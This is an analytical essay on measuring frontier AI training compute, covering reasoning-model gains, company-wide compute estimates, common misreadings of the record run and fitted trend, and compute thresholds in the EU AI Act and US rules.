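Scaling laws take parameters and pretraining tokens as inputs. Reinforcement learning changes neither, so these laws don't account for gains like that of DeepSeek-R1, which scored almost 7 ECI points more than DeepSeek-V3 after the same pretraining. GPT-5, which relied more on later training than on size, scored 3 points higher than Grok 4, possibly with a fifth of the compute (about 10^26 FLOP).

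Longer reasoning further weakens the link between training compute and scores, because the same trained model can score differently depending on how many tokens it may generate before answering. Training estimates don't include the compute used to generate those tokens. A model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4×10^14 FLOP to generate 1,000 tokens and 4×10^15 to generate 10,000. Ten billion answers of 10,000 tokens each would take 4×10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as training Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

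One way to keep the old scale is to convert the gains from reasoning into pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times more pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems. The pairs of models scored on the ECI suggested only four or five times more, probably because that index also covers skills that reasoning helps less. Both figures describe a single step from one kind of model to another, so neither gives a yearly rate. Companies publish too little about their later training for outsiders to fit one.

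Epoch AI finds that, since reasoning models appeared, models without reasoning have improved by 6 ECI points a year and the best score has risen by 14. Converted at the Llama rate, these correspond to effective compute growing about 4.5-fold and about 33-fold a year, respectively.

The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the standard estimates, because growth in physical compute alone would account for all 6 points and leave nothing for better algorithms. Companies had moved their best work to reasoning models by then, so their other models may be weaker than pretraining could have made them. Or the Llama models may give too high an estimate of the value of compute. Either way, the 8-point difference does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two groups contain different models from different companies.

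### Total compute as a third candidate

A company's total computing capacity might track progress better than its largest run, because the record leaves out compute used for experiments, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Epoch AI has estimated that capacity for five leading developers, counting all the compute they use for research, training and serving users.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval |
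|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

SpaceXAI, which had the largest known training run at the time, probably had the least compute of the five companies. OpenAI's total compute was 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and grew about 17-fold over the next two years, roughly quadrupling each year. The size of the largest known run grew tenfold over the same two years, effectively all at once when Grok 3 came out. By Nesov's rule of thumb, OpenAI could have done a run of Astra's size in under three weeks with all the compute it had at the end of 2025.

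OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and final training runs are a small part of research. They accounted for an estimated 10 per cent or so of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Similar estimates now exist for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations may be higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

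Some of the compute used for experiments later produces better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. Among experiments that took significant compute, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. But researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and private work.

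Total compute doesn't explain the pace of progress by itself. A fourfold yearly increase would add between 5 and 6 ECI points at the Llama rate, well short of 14. OpenAI's total compute also grew about as fast in 2024 as in 2025, while the best score rose slowly in early 2024 and quickly from that summer. OpenAI's total did keep growing through both flat stretches, which the record run can't show.

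Chip sales are a broader measure of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. These sales add to the world's total stock, which roughly tripled in 2025. Sales grew fastest in 2023, when the best score was rising slowly. A delay could explain part of that, since chips have to be installed and models trained before any benefit appears.

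Sales figures also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's because the company took a larger share, which it can keep doing only until the spare capacity runs out.

### What outsiders can observe

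Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from these figures. Analysts split each year's added power among Nvidia's chip models according to that year's sales, then divide each model's share by the power one chip needs in its server. As a check, they divide OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental price of a chip. The two estimates are close for 2025, at 1.74 and 1.64 million H100 equivalents, but further apart for 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

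The other companies' capacity is harder to measure. Anthropic's figure relies largely on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. Google and Meta own many chips, but outsiders have to guess how many go to their AI labs. There is also no agreed way to count the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, and the choice of method could change OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals by 10 to 25 per cent.

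The next table compares these measures with the record run and the fitted trend.

| Measure | What it tracks | What outsiders can see | Error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record run | The largest final run behind a released model | Hardware, model size or cost, if disclosed | Often a factor of 3 to 10, plus undisclosed runs | Two to seven months from training to release, then until someone estimates it |
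| Fitted trend | Average growth among leading models | The same details for dozens of models | 4.1–5.6× a year for top-five language models | About two and a half years to detect a slowdown from 4.5× to 3× |
| Effective compute | Training compute adjusted for better methods | Test scores and release dates, but often not compute | Yearly gain anywhere from 2× to 50×, which compounds | The record's delay, plus years of data to estimate the gain |
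| Company-wide compute | Capacity for research, training and users | Power, spending and data centres | About 30 per cent for OpenAI, up to 60 per cent for Google DeepMind | About nine months for the end-2025 estimates |
| New chip capacity | Computing power sold worldwide | Chip makers' sales | Small for total sales, large for any one developer's share | Little, since sales come a quarter or two before use |

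## How each measure is misread

Most bad arguments from the record run or the fitted trend combine a correct figure with an unchecked assumption. The four arguments below all have published versions, although some of the writers meant something more careful than readers may take away.

### Whether the flat record showed that scaling had failed

In autumn 2024, headlines declared that scaling was dead because companies were reportedly benefiting too little from larger pretraining runs. Later releases seemed to confirm this, according to Transformer. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025, and GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT model had used far more than its predecessor.

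The flat compute record fits the same story. Written out in full, the argument from it is:

1. Between March 2023 and early 2025, the largest known training run hardly grew.
2. Companies could have trained much larger models.
3. Companies train larger models whenever they expect the improvement to justify the cost.
4. So they must have expected too little improvement, because scaling had stopped working.

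The flat stretch is well supported, but companies probably could not have trained much larger models in 2024. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023. By Nesov's rule of thumb, a run of Grok 3's size would have used all of them for four and a half months, leaving nothing for ChatGPT. A year later OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, according to an estimate Josh You of Epoch AI gave Transformer. A run of 10^27 FLOP would still have used about half of them for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible".

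A company may also skip a larger run because a cheaper method works better for now, as reinforcement learning did from late 2024. That choice reflects relative costs, and a company could make it even if larger runs improved models exactly as much as scaling laws predict.

The argument also conflates nobody training a larger model with somebody training one that disappoints. Only the second would count against scaling. The record series lists the compute of released models but no test scores, so a disappointing model would appear in it only if the company released it. If a company had trained a model on 2×10^26 FLOP in 2024, found it mediocre and shelved it, the record would look the same as if nobody had tried.

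The record for 2024 could show that no company had released a model known to be much larger than GPT-4, but not what such a model would have been able to do.

Shelved models also make the wall claim hard to dismiss. The reports of poor returns in 2024 concerned models that companies had trained or were training, so, if accurate, they are evidence of a kind the record omits. A lack of hardware does not explain the second flat stretch well, because from mid-2025 at least one site was big enough for a run of GPT-6 Astra's size. Someone who believes in a wall can reasonably say that companies with that much hardware would have trained a much larger model if they had expected it to be much better.

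Any model shelved in 2024 was probably too small to be a fair test of scaling. If Nesov is right about the clusters, nobody could have used more than about six times GPT-4's compute before the 100,000-chip clusters arrived. Earlier GPT releases had each been roughly 100 times larger than the last. On a logarithmic scale, a sixfold increase is 39 per cent of such a step, and a threefold increase is 24 per cent. A run that matched the predictions of scaling laws would therefore have disappointed anyone who expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5, the closest to a public test, scored about as well as the earlier trend implied.

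The reply is weaker for 2025 and 2026, because it depends on what companies were doing with the hardware. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithms before they commit to a long and expensive run. On that account, companies used the hardware for experiments before the next large run. This is plausible, and companies did spend most of their research compute on experiments, but low expectations could also have been a reason.

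"Wall" can also mean a physical limit. In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether such a limit would stop training compute from growing before 2030, and estimated the largest run each of several constraints would allow by then.

| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across a network of US data centres | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Supply of training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
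| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Latency (delays between operations that must happen in sequence) | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Even the lowest figure is 200 times the 2024 record and about ten times Astra's compute, so these limits aren't why the record stopped rising in 2024. Whether such large runs would be worth their cost is a separate question.

Astra leads in both compute and test scores, which makes it less likely that scaling stopped helping at GPT-4's scale, although reinforcement learning may account for much of Astra's performance. The more modest claim that extra pretraining brought less improvement per dollar than reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 still holds. The evidence for it comes from test scores and costs, and the flat record for the largest training run adds almost nothing.

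### Fivefold growth and next year's model

The opposite mistake is to assume that if the fitted trend shows training compute growing fivefold a year, next year's best model will use five times as much as this year's.

Some published extrapolations are careful. Rahman and colleagues calculated in April 2024 that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if fourfold growth continued. In the main scenario of Epoch AI's 2025 projection of model counts, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. Growth at that rate from Grok 3 onwards would give about 4.8×10^27 FLOP for September 2026, roughly five times what Astra used. Both calculations assume that the trend continues smoothly, and readers can easily leave out that condition when they repeat the number.

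The prediction needs three things to be true. Leading models' compute must have grown about fivefold a year on average, which it has. The average must hold for another year, which is a reasonable guess. And this year's model and next year's must lie equally far above or below the trend line, which there is no reason to expect. If r₁ and r₂ are the residuals of two models released t years apart, then at the fitted rate of 4.8 times a year

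C₂ / C₁ = 4.8^t × 10^(r₂ − r₁)

Top-five language models typically lie within a factor of about 2.2 of the fitted trend line. If their residuals are independent, the 90 per cent interval for growth in training compute between two such models released a year apart is 0.8 to 30 times. For two released ten years apart, it is 4.0 to 5.8 times a year. Even if the trend never changes, the average growth rate is therefore nearly useless over one year, though it is informative over a decade.

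A single company's releases vary just as much, as the next table shows for OpenAI's main models. The GPT-5 figure, about 10^26 FLOP, is a rough estimate.

| From | To | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 2.8 | 4.5× |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.9× |
| GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | 1.1 | about 8× |
| GPT-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 3.6× |

The measured growth rate of training compute ranges from under two to about eight times a year, depending on which models are used as the start and end points. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at five times a year gives about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5, which is ten times too high. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at the same rate gives about 5.6×10^26 FLOP for Astra, which is too low by nearly half.

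A company's training compute can grow fivefold a year on average even if its runs don't grow in most years. Josh You told Transformer that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years would require roughly fivefold growth. A company on that schedule would match the trend over six years, but a forecast of five times more compute for the following year would always be wrong, because its largest run would either stay the same size or grow 100-fold.

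Readers also mistake the prediction about the largest model for a prediction about the best one. The trend is fitted to models trained with a lot of compute, and the model with the highest test scores has often used less compute than the largest model.

Forecasting from the supply of chips instead of the trend doesn't guarantee a better forecast for a given year. You's forecast in late 2025 was that there would be no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Astra came within about 10 per cent of that total in September 2026, if the press figure is right. His forecast was still much closer than one that assumed fivefold growth from Grok 3, because he considered whether a company could spare the chips.

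Extrapolation is easier to defend over longer periods. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI extended growth of about four times a year and concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade if companies were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. It left open whether they would. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 would now require the record to grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year from Astra, slightly less than its average since GPT-3. The second flat stretch has left the record below forecasts for 2026, but the 2030 projection is still within reach.

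### Spread and advance

By the end of 2024, ten models had at least as much estimated training compute as GPT-4, which had been alone at that level in March 2023. It is tempting to describe this as progress at the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use the phrase "the very frontier" for newcomers near GPT-4's scale. That is harmless in a paper about counting models, and it was accurate for 2024, when GPT-4 was within a factor of 2.4 of the record. But it invites this argument:

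1. Many more models now have GPT-4's training compute.
2. Models with GPT-4's training compute are at the frontier.
3. So the frontier has advanced.

"Frontier" has two meanings. It can mean the group of leading models, as when Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that growth among frontier models had slowed to match the overall trend, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at its release. It can also mean the largest training run to date. The number of models near that record can increase without anyone exceeding it, so such an increase doesn't show that the frontier has advanced in the second sense.

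In 2023 and 2024, many models reached about GPT-4's training compute, but the record rose little. Grok 3 then raised it ninefold. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which stops in mid-2025, has numerical estimates for 25 models. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is speculative, are above 10^26. The other 23 are between 1.0×10^25 and 6.4×10^25, and the median of all 25 is 2.5×10^25, barely more than GPT-4. Two years after GPT-4 came out, the typical model on the list still used about as much compute, even though the list leaves out everything below 10^25.

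One version of the argument is sound. If "frontier" means the leading group, its average compute rose 13.5-fold in less than two years. That matters for competition, prices and the number of companies a regulator has to watch. It doesn't mean that the largest run grew 13.5-fold or that anyone could train a model that was impossible to train before. The best test scores did rise a good deal in 2024, but mostly through reasoning models, which nobody built just by reaching GPT-4's scale.

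An increase in the number of developers training at a given scale can also come before a new compute record. xAI first reached GPT-4's scale with Grok-2 in August 2024 and set a record with Grok 3 six months later. Most other developers that first reached that scale in 2024 have not set one, so such an increase is weak evidence that a new record is coming soon.

Reporting both how many models exceed a fixed amount of training compute and how much the record has grown over the same period avoids confusing the two. Laws that use compute thresholds depend on the number of models above the threshold, but people often discuss them as though they depended on the growth of the record.

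### Legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Developers must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of being able to foresee that it will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The notification must include an estimate of the compute and explain how it was calculated. The developer can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

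The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now investigate developers and order them to correct problems (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

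In the United States, the usual regulatory threshold has been 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it for reporting requirements, and the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used it to identify "controlled models" for export rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. California adopted the same threshold in a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025.

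People often describe a training-compute threshold by the models it covered at the start. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, says that the stricter European duties fall on developers of "the most capable models". The reasoning is that more compute makes a model more capable, and only the largest models exceeded 10^25 FLOP when negotiators settled the rules in December 2023, so a model above the threshold must be among the most capable. This was roughly true in 2023 but has become less true since.

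| Date | Largest known run divided by 10^25 FLOP | Known models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.1 | 1 |
| December 2023 | 5.0 | 4 |
| December 2024 | 5.0 | 21 |
| Mid-2025 | 46 | 33 |
| September 2026 | nearly 100 | no public count |

The counts come from Epoch AI's list, which has no numerical estimate for three of the 21 models and eight of the 33. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it believed, but couldn't confirm, were below the threshold. During 2024 the threshold stayed at a fifth of the record, while the number of models above it rose from 4 to 21. So when the record is flat, a fixed threshold stays close to the largest run, but the number of regulated models can still grow.

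A very capable model can also fall below the threshold, as OpenAI's o1-mini probably did when it led the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2024. The Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

The best defence of a fixed threshold is that it was never meant to rank models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, further removed from it than capability is, but relatively easy to measure. It recommends against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute, and credits the EU and Biden's executive order with mostly avoiding this. If a threshold only triggers closer scrutiny, it can acceptably cover some models that turn out to be harmless. Regulators can also set priorities among the models it covers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators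 should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models.

Better algorithms are another reason not to raise the threshold whenever the compute record rises. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, a model trained on 10^25 FLOP in September 2026 would match one trained on between 5×10^25 and 10^27 FLOP with the methods of December 2023. If models at the original threshold were dangerous enough to deserve attention then, models trained with the same compute deserve more attention now, however far they are below the largest training run.

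### Projected model counts

Whether regulators can cope depends on how many models cross each compute threshold. Kumar and Manning project how much compute developers will use for training each year, then divide it among models of different sizes based on past allocations. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90 per cent intervals), with more models added each year than the year before.

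A threshold can also move with the record, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The median forecast is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan for that roughly stable number, whereas the number of models above a fixed compute threshold keeps growing.

Five weeks later, Epoch AI published a separate projection, with an interactive tool, that starts from the largest run instead of the total. Epoch AI calculates the compute of each year's largest model from the cost of the biggest training cluster, the performance of its chips per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models are distributed below that record much as they have been since 2010, but adjusts how many lie within a factor of ten of it. Finally, it draws as many models from this distribution as it expects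 developers to release. The three scenarios differ in the inputs shown here.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models within a factor of ten of the record, released in 2030 | All notable models released in 2030 | Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 68 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 162 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 310 | 528 |

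The projection includes only notable models with compute estimates, and it counts models built on the same pretraining run as one. Under the guidelines for the EU AI Act, a modified model counts as new if the modification took more than a third of the original compute. The number of models counted under the Act could therefore grow faster than the projection as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning.

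When Epoch AI tested the method on data up to 2022, its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four thresholds, compared with 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. The shape of the distribution creates more uncertainty for the later years, because using the pattern from one unusual year instead of another can change the counts by a factor of two.

The two projections agree reasonably well about fixed thresholds. Epoch AI's median projection is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of that year. But Epoch AI's work can't confirm that a moving threshold would give a steady count, because it assumes the number of models near the record.

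If the largest training run stopped growing, the effect on the number of models above a compute threshold would depend on the threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, far below the record, the count would change little for years, because smaller developers would keep passing that threshold as they did in 2024. At 10^27 FLOP, just above Astra's estimated compute, the count would stay at zero, compared with more than 100 models by 2030 in Epoch AI's median scenario.

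The American figure of 10^26 is now about a tenth of the record. If the record stayed at Astra's level, only models within a factor of ten of it would reach that figure. Epoch AI's median scenario has about 27 such models from 2027 to 2029. With the 30 or so it projected by the start of 2027, the total would be about 57, a quarter of the median projection and close to the conservative one. If about 20 models came within a factor of ten of the record each year, as in 2024, the total would still be only about 90.

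That crowding is a problem for the moving threshold. Kumar and Manning's model gives 31 models within a factor of ten of the record for 2024, about twice the 14 to 16 it gives for later years. Total training compute kept growing in 2024 while the largest run didn't, so more of it went to models just below the record. The count therefore stays steady only if the record grows steadily, which it rarely does.

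If extra duties applied to models trained with more than a tenth of the record compute, a jump in the record would exempt some existing models. On 16 February 2025, the threshold would have been 5.0×10^24 FLOP. The release of xAI's Grok 3 the next day would have raised it to 4.6×10^25. Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have been the only earlier model with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's list to remain above it. Models from Meta and OpenAI would have become exempt, though they were no safer than before.

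Regulators could soften this by averaging the record over several years or by changing the threshold only at fixed dates. They would still need to know the record, and outside estimates for leading models are often uncertain by a factor of three or more. The Commission should have better information than outside analysts, because developers have to send it compute estimates for models above 10^25 FLOP, including those they don't disclose to the public.
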